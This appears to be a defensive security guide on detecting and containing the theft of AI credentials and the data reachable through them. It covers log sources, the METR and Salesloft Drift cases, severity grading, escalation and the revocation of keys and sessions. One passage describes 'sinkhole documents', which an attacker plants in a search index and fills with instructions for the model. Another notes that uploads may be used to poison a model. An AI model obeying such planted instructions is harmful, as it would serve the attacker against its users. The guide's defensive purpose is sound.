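The request numbers link the employee's 310 questions to the 1,240 documents. Comparing the two totals shows that at least 1,040 of the documents were outside the employee's permissions. Finding the exact number requires the document IDs. For example, if only 150 of the 1,240 documents were on the permission list, the number outside the employee's permissions would be 1,090.

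The gateway's log may not fully show which documents were retrieved. Each prompt contains the retrieved passages, but the size limit in Graeber's gateway log would cut off more than two fifths of a prompt with eight 300-word passages. The remaining text might not include document names, so somebody would have to recognise each document from its wording.

An alert could have caught this much earlier. The simplest version compares the number of different documents each person receives in a day with that person's usual number. A stricter version checks each retrieved document against the permissions in the original store. It needs no baseline and would have fired at the first forbidden document. The check must not use the permissions in the index, because the fault that let the document through would also hide it from the alert. Recent permission changes will cause some false alarms.

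If the system had passed through the employee's identity and the index had held correct permissions, the same 310 questions could have returned passages from at most 200 documents. Somebody who stole the login could still have read all 200 without exceeding the employee's permissions. Defenders could then have detected the theft only from the number, timing or subjects of the questions.

### Signs in each kind of source

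| Source | Signs of theft | Where to look | Logged by default? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | One user receives unusually many documents; searches work through a subject or a list of names; a program that only searches starts listing indexes | Query.Search, Query.Lookup and Indexes.List on Azure; Retrieve and RetrieveAndGenerate on Bedrock | No | A large research task; a test of the index |
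| Database | A new form of query; a count of a whole table; far more rows than usual | The database's query or audit log | Often not | A new software release; a monthly report |
| Connector | A new consent; a login from an unfamiliar network; a mass export | Login, consent and query logs of the connected application | Varies; detailed query logs may need a separate service | The supplier moves its servers; a planned data transfer |
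| Uploaded or training files | A listing of files followed by downloads | Files_GetFileContent with code 200 on Azure OpenAI; GetObject for Amazon's S3 storage | No | A backup; a new training run |

A Microsoft employee confirmed in reply to O'Regan (2025) that the customer has to set up the search log in Azure AI Search, as with Azure OpenAI. Without it, the activity log shows that somebody used a query key but not what they searched for.

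Zhang and colleagues suggest watching a search index for a single document that keeps appearing in the results of unrelated users, which they call a "sinkhole document". An attacker may have written it to match many different questions and filled it with instructions for the model. Legitimate documents can also appear often, as the holiday policy will in December, so somebody has to read the document before deciding whether it is malicious.

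The form of a database query is its text with the specific values removed. An ordinary application sends the same few forms thousands of times, so a new one stands out. New forms are a poor warning sign for assistants that write their own queries, because these assistants produce new forms all day. It is better to track which tables they read and how many rows they receive. An assistant's first read of the payroll table deserves attention however the query is phrased.

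An alert for new consents fires when somebody approves an application's request to read company data. An attacker may have tricked an employee into approving it, and the application then keeps its access even if the employee changes their password. However, an attacker who steals the access token of an already approved connector creates no new consent, so this alert needs to run alongside the network and export alerts.

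Downloads of training files are among the easier signs to interpret, because the company normally keeps its own copies and its programs rarely need to download them again. Uploads also warrant an alert, because an intruder may be trying to poison a model. Graeber lists the Azure upload operations as Files_Upload and Files_Import, with result code 201.

The log may still not identify who downloaded the files. A customer in Microsoft Q&A's *Data diagnostic from Azure Storage Account doesn't capture RequesterID* had turned on logging for stored files but found the user fields empty. Microsoft's support staff traced this to the customer's use of account keys, which are shared and so don't identify individual users.

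### METR's exposed query service

In early May 2026, about two months after the theft of its API key, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. METR says the hackers seemed to be after money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses. METR saw them try stolen passwords against its login providers, attempt to obtain access tokens, scan newly launched services and send phishing messages to staff.

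After the tip, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a service that ran database queries. It was part of a public website for reading transcripts of AI evaluations. The service could only read data, and by default it searched only published records, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished ones too.

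Those unpublished records should have concerned only models that anyone can use, but somebody had mistakenly loaded data from METR's sensitive category into the same database. That category covers private models and models' hidden reasoning. The query service was read-only, which protected the records from changes but not from disclosure, so a fault in it could have exposed the sensitive data too.

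METR took the service down in the general shutdown, then put it back a few days later without noticing anything wrong. It learned of the bug only when an independent security researcher found and reported it. METR then took the service offline again and paid the researcher a bounty.

The attackers had reached the service before METR knew about the campaign, but METR believes they only probed it in passing and missed the bug. METR considers it highly unlikely that they obtained the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, work out how to use it, identify the right records and download them, all without causing an error message. It also found that the attackers did not try the service again after it came back online.

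This is reasonable evidence, because people exploring an unfamiliar database usually make mistakes. A complete list of the queries and the records each returned would be stronger evidence, because it would settle the question directly. METR does not say how complete its query log was in May, but it has since extended its logging of database queries and moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems.

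A company with a similar service could set up an alert for any public query that accesses an unpublished table. It could also search the database regularly for the names of confidential projects or models. Such searches might have found METR's misplaced records before anyone outside did.

### The theft through Salesloft's Drift connector

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales records and support cases. To connect to Salesforce, Drift held access tokens for its customers' accounts.

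According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises Mandiant's investigation, an attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 to download code and add a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

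Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published what it found in its logs. The last column of the table below gives a rule that might have caught each step.

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did | Possible alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in with the connector's credential and listed every type of record | Login from a network the connector does not use |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them | New form of query |
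| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users; listed recently active users; checked the limits on requests | Whole-table counts by a connector |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted all support cases | The same |
| 17 August, 11:11:23 | Logged in from a different address | Another new network |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the support cases | Mass export |
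| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job | Job deleted soon after it finished |

The export took less than three and a half minutes, so someone alerted when it began could hardly have stopped it. An alert on the second network would have given 33 seconds' warning. An alert on the first login, nearly 109 hours before the export, would have left time to investigate and cut off the connector.

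Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a published list of IP addresses and that customers should treat a successful login from any other address as suspect. The list has to contain exact addresses. The attacker's first address belonged to AWS, which also hosted Drift, so a rule that accepted any AWS address could have let the attacker through. A customer without the list could have built one from the connector's past logins.

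The queries were also unusual for a website chat agent, which normally looks up or creates one record at a time. To find them, Larsen and colleagues recommend reviewing Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs for the connector's account, especially the UniqueQuery events, which record the queries it ran. They also suggest asking Salesforce support for the attacker's exact queries, which may help customers whose own logs are incomplete. The attacker deleted jobs, but this did not affect the logs, and Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

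Records of what people typed into the chat agent would not have helped, because the attacker sent queries straight to Salesforce with the stolen token. Passing each user's identity through to Salesforce would not have been practical either, because visitors to a public website usually have no account at the company. The connector therefore needs its own account, but the company can restrict which records that account may read and which addresses it may connect from.

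Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Salesloft had cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August and published a notice, but Cloudflare did not yet know its own data was affected. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted credentials, because the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare searched the same data and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers may have pasted into support messages. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

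The theft extended beyond Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, but it used Drift, so it checked its systems. It found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email.

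## Judging an alert and escalating it inside the organisation

When an alert fires, the person on duty has to decide whether to close it, investigate further or escalate it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. It defines an incident as something that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or a security or acceptable-use policy. A stolen key is therefore an incident even before the thief uses it. The team doesn't need proof to declare an incident, because the guidance applies the criteria to what the team assumes as well as what it knows.

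*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, gives a newer and narrower working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, the systems it enables or the information on them. Stolen access that only runs up a bill fits this definition poorly, because the model keeps working and no data leaks. A company writing its own criteria should therefore keep the older definition's clause about policy violations.

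### The first four checks

| Check | Who or what can answer it | Escalate without an answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Does a planned test, release or new customer explain the use? | Release calendar, test schedule and list of new customers; then the product's on-call engineer | 5 minutes |
| Does the key's owner recognise the source? | The owner named in the company's list of keys; then a named deputy | 10 minutes |
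| What else can the credential do? | Permission settings at the provider, cloud platform and gateway; then the platform owner | 10 minutes |
| Is it still in use? | The newest log entries for the credential | 5 minutes |

A release explains an alert only if the size, timing and source of the extra traffic all match what the release was expected to produce. Suppose the calendar lists a release that should add 40,000 requests a day, but the alert shows 95,000 extra. That leaves 55,000 requests a day unexplained, so the analyst should go on to the next check.

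The analyst should phone the key's owner rather than message them, because an intruder may be reading the owner's messages. An open question such as "What do you have running in Frankfurt?" works better than "Is this you?", which a busy person may answer with a quick yes. If the owner is the suspect, for instance because their login has read hundreds of unrelated files, the analyst should skip the call and go to the incident lead, who can involve human resources.

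A key's name is a poor guide to what the key can do, as the owners of old Google Maps keys discovered when those keys began to work with Gemini. If nobody can list a key's permissions within ten minutes, the analyst should assume that it can do everything its owner can.

A credential whose activity has dropped is still dangerous. In the Wiz case, the stolen keys were used for as few as 14 calls a day before the heavy use began. The analyst should note the time of the newest log entry, since a log that arrives 40 minutes late can make an active key look idle.

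Some warnings come from outside, as METR's did in May. Nelson and colleagues want every organisation to give outsiders a way to report incidents and to have someone monitor it. The same four checks apply to these reports.

The time limits in the table are suggestions and add up to half an hour. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes software that asks staff to confirm new logins and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. That is a reasonable backstop for slow cases, but the theft of nearly $1 million in Google's report took less than eight hours. Such a rule also helps only if an alert has fired. METR published its rule in February, a month before the theft that METR overlooked for three weeks.

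### Grading what is at stake

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend grading an AI incident by both what the intruder did and what they could have reached. This is useful in the first hour, when the team can look up a credential's permissions but may know little about how it was used. The table below applies this approach through three questions. The last is about safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

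| Level | What does the credential permit? | How sensitive is the data in reach? | Which model does it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model requests under a small hard spending limit | None, or already public | Public, with its usual safeguards |
| Moderate | Model requests with a high spending limit or none | Internal, with little harm if it leaked | Open only to approved customers |
| High | Reading stored data, or changing models and settings | Customers' documents or personal data | Unreleased, or restricted by a government |
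| Critical | Creating credentials, widening permissions or deleting logs | Passwords, trade secrets, or data that could endanger someone | Any model without safeguards |

The highest of the three answers sets the level. Meghnagi and colleagues report that a guide by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, uses the same principle and scores five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). An average could hide the danger of, for example, a key with a $50 limit, no stored data and access to a model without safeguards. It would score 1, 1 and 4, which averages 2, even though its holder could get help with attacks on other people. If nobody can answer one of the questions, the team should use the worst plausible answer until somebody can.

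Organisations can do most of this grading before any alert. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises them to set up severity scoring as part of their preparation, but leaves the scores to future work. A company can store a severity level beside each key in its list and show it in the alert.

Nelson and colleagues ask the first reviewer to estimate urgency separately from severity. A key rated Moderate that is costing $2,000 a minute may need attention before one rated High that somebody disabled an hour ago.

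METR sorts both its data and its keys into four categories.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results already public | None listed |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results that involve only public models, and those models' outputs | Keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include a model's hidden reasoning | Keys to hidden reasoning, private models or models without production safeguards |
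| 4. Highly sensitive information | Business secrets, such as model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

Models under government access restrictions also belong in category 3. METR calls the list simplified, and its confidentiality policy has six levels.

Both of METR's incidents show a limit of such categories. The key stolen in March was in category 2, which correctly reflected its sensitivity but not the cost of losing a key with no spending limit. The database exposed in May was labelled category 2 but contained misplaced category 3 data, so an analyst who trusted the label would have graded the exposure too low.

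METR considered both incidents near-misses. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term more narrowly, for an occurrence that did not become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The May exposure comes close to that definition, but the March theft does not, because somebody used the key for weeks. A company that records such thefts as near-misses will undercount its incidents.

Three invented cases show how the severity table works.

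| Case | Permissions | Data | Model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test key with a $20 monthly limit | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Production key that can read customers' documents | High | High | Low | High |
| Key to an unreleased model, with no stored data | Moderate | Low | High, or Critical if the safeguards are off | Critical until the developer confirms that they are on |

The analyst can disable the test key on their own and tell its owner the next morning. They should still ask where the key was stored, because a production key in the same file would raise the grade to High. A production key is graded High even if the thief has only used it to generate poems, because it also gives access to the customers' documents.

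An analyst may not be allowed to know what a key opens if it gives access to an unreleased model. METR limits information about such models to the researchers directly involved and refers to each model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". The list of keys should give a level for each codename and name somebody who knows the details, so that the analyst can escalate without learning them.

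### Who decides what

Meghnagi and colleagues warn that an AI incident has at least four natural owners, and that no one responds if their roles haven't been settled. The division below is one way to settle them. The times run from the first check that fails or goes unanswered.

| Role | Decides | When to call |
|---|---|---|
| On-call analyst | Whether the checks explain the alert; whether to disable a Low key | Every alert |
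| Incident lead | Whether to declare an incident, its level, and whether to cut off a production credential | Moderate and above, within 15 minutes |
| Model or platform owner | How to cut off access with the least disruption | Moderate and above, within 30 minutes |
| Data owner | How sensitive the data is, and which services matter most | High and above, within an hour |
| Legal and privacy staff | Whether a law or contract may require a notice | High and above, within an hour |
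| Executives | Whether to shut down a critical service, and what to say publicly | Critical, within an hour; High, the same day |

Each role needs a deputy, and an unanswered call should pass to the deputy after five minutes. If neither the incident lead nor the deputy answers, the analyst needs advance written permission to disable a High or Critical credential alone. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving everyone the authority their responsibilities require, and say most incident policies state who may disconnect or shut down systems.

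An organisation may have to make its largest decisions early in an incident, as METR did when it shut down its public services in May. In many companies only an executive could order a shutdown like that, so the company should decide in advance who can order one overnight.

Legal and privacy staff should hear of a High case before anyone has confirmed that data left, because some notification deadlines are short.

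### Where the guidance differs

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project on AI security, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, still calls it a useful resource and adds that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents. Microsoft gives its advice in a blog post and in *Incident response readiness for AI systems*.

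| | CoSAI | Microsoft | Nelson and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | An incident commander, accountable for declaring the incident | One person in command, who need not be the deepest technical expert | An incident lead is optional |
| Who can stop a service | The commander is accountable, an engineer does it, and legal staff advise | Whoever has the authority, which must be clear beforehand | Leadership may decide on critical services |
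| What sets severity | Spread, regulatory exposure and effect on customers | The setting, the people affected and the nature of the content | Factors the organisation chooses, such as data impact and the stage of the attack |
| How fast to act | Escalation should match severity | At least one containment step must be possible within 60 minutes of declaration | Depends on scope, likely impact, time pressure and available staff |

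For a stolen credential, CoSAI's clear assignment of roles is the most useful guidance on who should be in charge. An incident that involves a model, a cloud account and customers' files needs one person who can settle disagreements, whereas an optional lead may be enough for a routine infection on one laptop.

CoSAI's framework is weaker on severity. It makes product managers accountable for defining severity in response playbooks, while security operations staff do the work. Product managers know what an outage would cost, but they also have a reason to keep the product running, so the incident lead should make the final decision on the severity level of a live incident. One of CoSAI's sample playbooks, for poisoned training data, has a fixed severity score of 75, so a poisoned canteen assistant would get the same score as a poisoned medical one.

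Microsoft makes almost the same point, with the example that a wrong medical answer is more serious than a wrong trivia answer. But its guidance is mainly about models that produce harmful output, so its severity factors don't include what a stolen key gives access to. Microsoft's page also refers readers to the 2012 version of NIST's guidance, which NIST replaced in 2025.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation, which adds people or time, from elevation, which involves more senior managers. Dealing with the production key may occupy five engineers for a night without involving the chief executive. One engineer can disable the key to the unreleased model in a minute, but an executive should probably phone the model's developer.

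NIST's guidance is likely to change. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work an update for AI incidents and clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users. The newer document from NIST, NSA and CISA doesn't provide this guidance, because it covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and expressly excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example through prompt injection.

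### Escalating early without wearing people out

Microsoft argues that nobody should be penalised for escalating early, because an unnecessary escalation costs little and a late one can cost a great deal. Whether that holds depends on how many of the alerts are real. Suppose each escalation takes three people half an hour at $100 an hour each, so it costs $150. In the theft Google reported, half an hour's delay cost about $62,500, so escalating would pay for itself even if only one alert in 400 were real. In the slower theft from METR, half an hour's delay cost about $595, so about one alert in four would have to be real.

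A company with 12 false alarms a day and one stolen key a month would spend $54,000 a month if it escalated every alert. If the first checks explained nine in ten false alarms, the cost would fall to $5,400. The checks are therefore usually worth a short delay, particularly since people who are repeatedly woken by false alarms start to ignore the phone.

If an alert involves a High or Critical credential, the analyst should call the incident lead as soon as one check fails and finish the others during the call. This is because estimates of financial loss leave out customers' documents, which a company can't get back once somebody has copied them. For Low and Moderate credentials, the analyst can usually complete all four checks before calling, unless the spending is extreme.

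When one alert rule keeps causing needless escalations, the team should fix the rule rather than blame the analyst. METR logs and reviews confidentiality slips and near-misses, and encourages staff to report lapses. A similar log of escalations would show which rules waste people's time and which escalations came too late.

### The first message

Microsoft advises responders to state clearly what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about each. A first message about the production key might read as follows.

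> Subject: Possible misuse of a production key, provisional level High, 14:32 UTC
>
> Known: The key ending 4c1f has sent 6,200 requests from 203.0.113.7 since 13:52. No test, release or new customer explains them, and the key's owner does not recognise the address. The key can read customers' uploaded documents. The newest log entry is from 14:29.
>
> Assumed: Somebody outside the company has the key and can read all of those documents.
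>
> Unknown: Whether anyone has opened a document, how the key leaked, and whether the same person has other keys.
>
> Under way: The platform owner is preparing a replacement key. The analyst is saving the logs.
>
> Decision needed: The incident lead has to decide by 14:40 whether to disable the key now. Disabling it would stop customers' document search until the replacement works.
>
> Next update: 15:00, even if nothing has changed.

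When assumptions are kept separate from facts, people can act on the assumptions without repeating them to a customer as fact. Unknowns also need careful wording. At 14:32, "We have no evidence that anyone opened a document" would be true only because nobody has looked yet, but an executive could easily read it as good news.

The message should never contain the key, and it should go through a channel that the intruder probably can't read. If it concerns an unreleased model, it should use the codename. The title of the emergency call should also leave out sensitive information, because METR's list of easy mistakes includes putting such information in calendar entries, which appear on meeting-room booking displays.

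## Containing the intrusion

In the sample message about the production key, the incident lead had eight minutes to decide whether to disable the key. Disabling it is only one step in containment, and the order of the steps matters. For example, if the team ends the intruder's sessions while the stolen key still works, the intruder can open new ones.

### The order of the steps

1. Save evidence that would vanish, such as the memory of a running machine or an agent's current conversation. Provider logs will still exist in an hour, so they can wait.
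2. Block the stolen credential, so that the intruder can neither use it nor open new sessions with it.
3. End the sessions already issued from it, because many of them outlive the key.
4. Look for keys, accounts and remote logins that the intruder added, since these work without the stolen credential.
5. Cut off the connectors and data sources the intruder could reach until somebody has checked them. If the credential could read customers' documents, a second person should do this while the first blocks the credential.
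6. Replace every secret on the affected machine, because the intruder may have copied them all.
7. Confirm that the old credential fails by trying to use it.

The team has to save evidence quickly. In the fastest theft that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported, five minutes cost about $10,400. Smith's checklist in *AI Token Jacking* puts exporting the logs before disabling the key, but a table in the same article reverses the order. Disabling the key first is right for a stolen model key, because it erases no logs. CoSAI wants forensic copies made before containment, which makes more sense for an assistant that remembers past conversations, because one of CoSAI's containment measures is to purge the conversation history, which an investigator will probably need. If the intruder was on a company machine, the team should disconnect it from the network but leave it running, because switching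 it off erases its memory.

Disabling a key is usually better than deleting it. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains that a customer can deactivate a long-term key and reactivate it later, which helps if the team has blocked the wrong one. Reactivation requires ordinary AWS credentials, so a thief who has only the Bedrock key can't do it. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* also recommends disabling a key before deleting it, but warns that the web console can't disable keys. Staff need to use the command-line tool or the API, and should practise with it before an incident.

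Deleting a key may not block access immediately. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials in which researchers deleted a Google API key and kept sending requests with it. The keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped after about a minute and service account keys after about five seconds. Google at first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May as a top-priority bug. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of an older key to take effect and monitoring the key's usage throughout.

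The delay also gives an intruder time to create new access. Leon mentions an earlier finding that deleted AWS keys kept working for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials with them. The search for added access should therefore run up to when the old credential stopped working, which may be well after someone deleted it. Google Cloud advises checking for new service account keys, new user accounts and project-wide SSH keys. It also advises checking who holds the Service Account Token Creator role, which lets its holder issue access tokens for a service account without having its key. On Bedrock, deleting a key doesn't delete the AWS user account created with it, so the team has to remove the account separately.

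Sources differ on how many secrets to replace. Smith recommends replacing the other secrets from the same environment only where the evidence supports it. That suits a key that leaked by itself, for instance in a web page, but it is too narrow for a machine that an intruder controlled, because reading a password file may leave no trace. METR replaced every credential on its researcher's machine. Google Cloud warns that an intruder can copy access tokens to another computer and keep using them after losing access to the first. The new secrets should go onto a clean machine, or the intruder may copy them too.

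One failed request doesn't prove that the old credential has stopped working. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one of Leon's trials, but only 5% did in another. Somebody who tried the key once at that point in the second trial would have had a 95% chance of wrongly concluding that it no longer worked. If each request succeeded or failed independently, the tester would need 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed. A simple request, such as one for the list of models, is enough. The tester should record the time and network address of each test so that nobody later mistakes it for the intruder's activity.

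### Why a session can outlive its key

A program often uses a key only once, to obtain an access token or another short-lived credential that it then uses to make requests. The service checks that this credential is genuine and has not expired, but doesn't normally check whether the original key still exists. Revoking the key therefore prevents new sessions but may leave existing ones open.

| What survives | How long it can last | How to end it early | Who else is affected |
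|---|---|---|---|
| AWS temporary credentials | 15 minutes to 36 hours | A rule that denies sessions begun before a chosen time | Everyone currently using the same role |
| A short-term Bedrock key | Up to 12 hours | The same rule, on the identity that generated the key | Other sessions of that identity |
| A Google service account's access token | 60 minutes, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended it | Disable or delete the account, or apply a deny policy | Every program that uses the account |
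| A Microsoft Entra ID access token | One hour by default | Continuous access evaluation, where the application supports it | That user |
| A web application's own login cookie | Whatever the application allows | The application has to end the session | That user |

The "Revoke active sessions" button in the AWS console blocks temporary credentials but doesn't cancel them. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button adds a rule that denies every action to anyone who began a session before a certain time. This works because AWS checks a credential's permissions at every request. The button's label is confusing because AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that these credentials "cannot be revoked" once issued.

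The rule covers sessions begun up to about 30 seconds after the team presses the button, because the rule takes time to spread through AWS. If the team presses it at 14:40:00, a session that began at 14:39 stops working, but an intruder who still has a working key can open a new session at 14:41 that the rule doesn't block. The rule also doesn't affect long-term keys, because requests signed with them don't include a session start time.

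Removing a role's permissions may not be enough either, because some resources, such as storage buckets, can have their own policies that grant the role access. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* tells customers to add an explicit denial for such a resource. It also warns that policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect.

Google Cloud says that service account tokens can't be revoked, but the team can block them by disabling the account. According to *Method*, the reference page for the disable command, Google then rejects existing tokens. This doesn't cancel the tokens, so any that haven't expired will work again if the team re-enables the account. Suppose the intruder obtains a one-hour token at 14:35 and the team disables the account at 14:40. Re-enabling it at 15:10 would give the intruder another 25 minutes. Google therefore advises waiting at least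 60 minutes before re-enabling the account, or longer if the company has extended the lifetime of its tokens.

When an employee's login is stolen, Microsoft recommends disabling the user's account, revoking their refresh tokens (which obtain new access tokens without another login) and disabling their devices. An access token the intruder already has may still work for up to an hour. Continuous access evaluation shortens this period by telling applications that support it about such changes in near real time.

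Many browser-based applications, possibly including the company assistant, issue their own login cookie after the employee signs in. Microsoft can't revoke that cookie, and the application might not check with Microsoft again until the cookie expires. The assistant's developers should therefore build a way to end one user's sessions and test it before they need it.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Speed | What it leaves open | Damage to legitimate users | Loss of evidence |
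|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a key | Seconds, or up to 23 minutes for older Google keys | Existing sessions; other keys | Every program that shares the key stops | None if disabled; deletion can make later attempts harder to trace |
| Organisation-wide denial rule | A few minutes on AWS | Services outside that cloud platform | Everyone the rule covers | None; blocked attempts still reach the log |
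| Network restriction | Usually minutes, where the service offers it | Requests sent from an approved network | Staff and programs at addresses missing from the list | None |
| Spending or rate limit | Immediate for a rate limit; ten minutes or more for some spending caps | All the data; any use below the limit | Everyone who shares the limit | None |
| Closing the endpoint | Usually minutes | The same key at other endpoints; data the intruder can reach directly | Everyone who uses the model there | Anything a self-hosted server kept only in memory |
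| Taking an index offline | Usually minutes | The original documents; use of the model | Document search stops | None if the team blocks queries; the index's contents if it deletes them |

On a cloud platform, an organisation-wide denial rule is the most complete of these measures because it also covers keys the team hasn't found yet. AWS says the rule for Bedrock has to name both the bedrock:CallWithBearerToken and bedrock-mantle:CallWithBearerToken permissions. If it names only the first, API keys keep working at the bedrock-mantle address.

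The rule can also target one user, as in Red Canary's sample rule, which denies everything to a suspicious user and leaves everyone else working. It relies on SourceIdentity, a label that AWS can attach to a session when it begins. The label stays the same if the intruder switches roles, whereas the session's name can change. This works only if the company was already setting SourceIdentity before the incident.

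When several programs share a stolen key, restricting it to their usual network addresses is often the least disruptive measure, because it blocks a thief elsewhere without interrupting the programs. Unit 42 recommends such restrictions against resale services, which send requests from their own servers. A list of approved addresses works better than a list of blocked ones, because a thief can use rotating proxies to keep changing address.

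Spending limits are a weak form of containment. Bitdefender notes that caps for Google's higher Gemini tiers range from $20,000 to $100,000 or more, so a thief can run up a large bill before reaching one. Caps also don't protect documents.

Providers can sometimes contain an intrusion more precisely than their customers can. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google Cloud tries to throttle malicious traffic while legitimate use continues, and treats suspending a whole project as a last resort. Asking a provider to do this is worthwhile, but customers shouldn't leave a stolen key active while they wait for a reply.

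Sometimes it is best to cut off the data source or the tools rather than the key. In the hypothetical case of the employee who received 1,240 documents, disabling that employee's login would stop one person, but the missing permissions would still expose the documents to everyone else. Taking the index offline would end the exposure for everyone. CoSAI similarly recommends quarantining the data source for an assistant that searches documents, and disabling tools for an agent that can act.

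### One key for six applications

Suppose six applications share one stolen key, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to replace it in each application. If the incident lead revokes the old key immediately, all six stop and come back one at a time over two hours. In a staged replacement, the engineer moves all six to new keys before revoking the old one. No application stops, but the intruder can keep using the stolen key for those two hours.

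Official advice tends to favour replacing credentials in stages. Google Cloud's general procedure is to create a new credential, deploy it everywhere and then revoke the old one. Smith's checklist instead calls for disabling the old key before creating its replacement.

The table below shows the invented cost of immediate revocation if the engineer repairs the most valuable application first.

| Application | Cost of an hour's outage | Time out of service | Total cost |
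|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' document search | $6,000 | 20 minutes | $2,000 |
| Support chat | $2,000 | 40 minutes | $1,333 |
| Invoice reader | $1,000 | 60 minutes | $1,000 |
| Programmers' assistant | $500 | 80 minutes | $667 |
| Translation tool | $300 | 100 minutes | $500 |
| Meeting summaries | $100 | 120 minutes | $200 |

The outage costs $5,700 in total. In the reverse order it would cost $17,400, so a company should decide on the order before an incident.

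The incident lead can also revoke the key partway through its replacement. The next table shows the combined cost of the remaining outage and the intruder's model use, with the model use calculated first at the average rate of the METR theft and then at the rate of the fastest theft in Google's report.

| When the lead revokes the key | Total cost at $1,190 an hour | Total cost at $125,000 an hour |
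|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $5,700 | $5,700 |
| After moving one application (20 minutes) | $2,800 | $44,100 |
| After moving three (one hour) | $1,660 | $125,500 |
| After moving all six (two hours) | $2,380 | $250,000 |

Immediate revocation is by far the cheapest response to the fast theft, but in the slow theft it is cheapest to move three applications first. The general rule is to revoke the key once the intruder costs more per hour than an outage of the applications still using it. Before any applications have moved, an outage of all six would cost $9,900 an hour. After the first three have moved, an outage of the other three would cost $900 an hour, which is less than the slow thief's $1,190.

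This result can change if the key also gives access to customers' documents. Suppose losing them would cost the company $1 million. In the slow theft, waiting an hour saves about $4,000, which is worthwhile only if the wait adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the chance that the intruder takes the documents. The attacker in the Drift case exported Cloudflare's support cases in under three and a half minutes, so an hour's wait could easily add far more than 0.4 points. The lead should therefore revoke the key immediately unless the team can block access to the documents by other means. The intruder may have already copied everything, in which case revocation comes too late, but the team will rarely know this in the first hour.

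Railway, a company that hosts applications, gave its customers a similar choice after disclosing a security incident on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that Railway advised customers to replace Google Cloud service account keys that might have leaked. Disabling the service account could stop access immediately but would interrupt every workload that used it.

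A staged replacement also needs a deadline, because it can drag on if nobody knows what the old key supports. According to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it had discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The choice is much easier if each application has its own key, because the theft of one key then stops only one application for 20 minutes, which costs at most $2,000 in this example.

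### Whether to watch the intruder first

There is a case for watching an intruder for a while before blocking them. An intruder whose credential is blocked learns that somebody has noticed, and may switch to another account or start deleting traces. The intruder Elastic described used eight identities in four accounts, so a team that blocked only the first identity it found would have left seven working. Watching might reveal the other identities and what the intruder is looking for.

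Microsoft takes the opposite view and recommends "containment before investigation", with the investigation running in parallel. While the team watches, the bill grows and the intruder may take more documents. The intruder may also use the model to attack people outside the company, and the company has no right to accept that risk for them.

Leaving a stolen credential active to watch the intruder may also teach the team little, since prompt logging may be off, and in a resale scheme the prompts reveal little about the thief. Blocking the credential can provide information too. If the intruder tries the blocked credential and then gets in with a different one from the same address, the team has found a second stolen credential.

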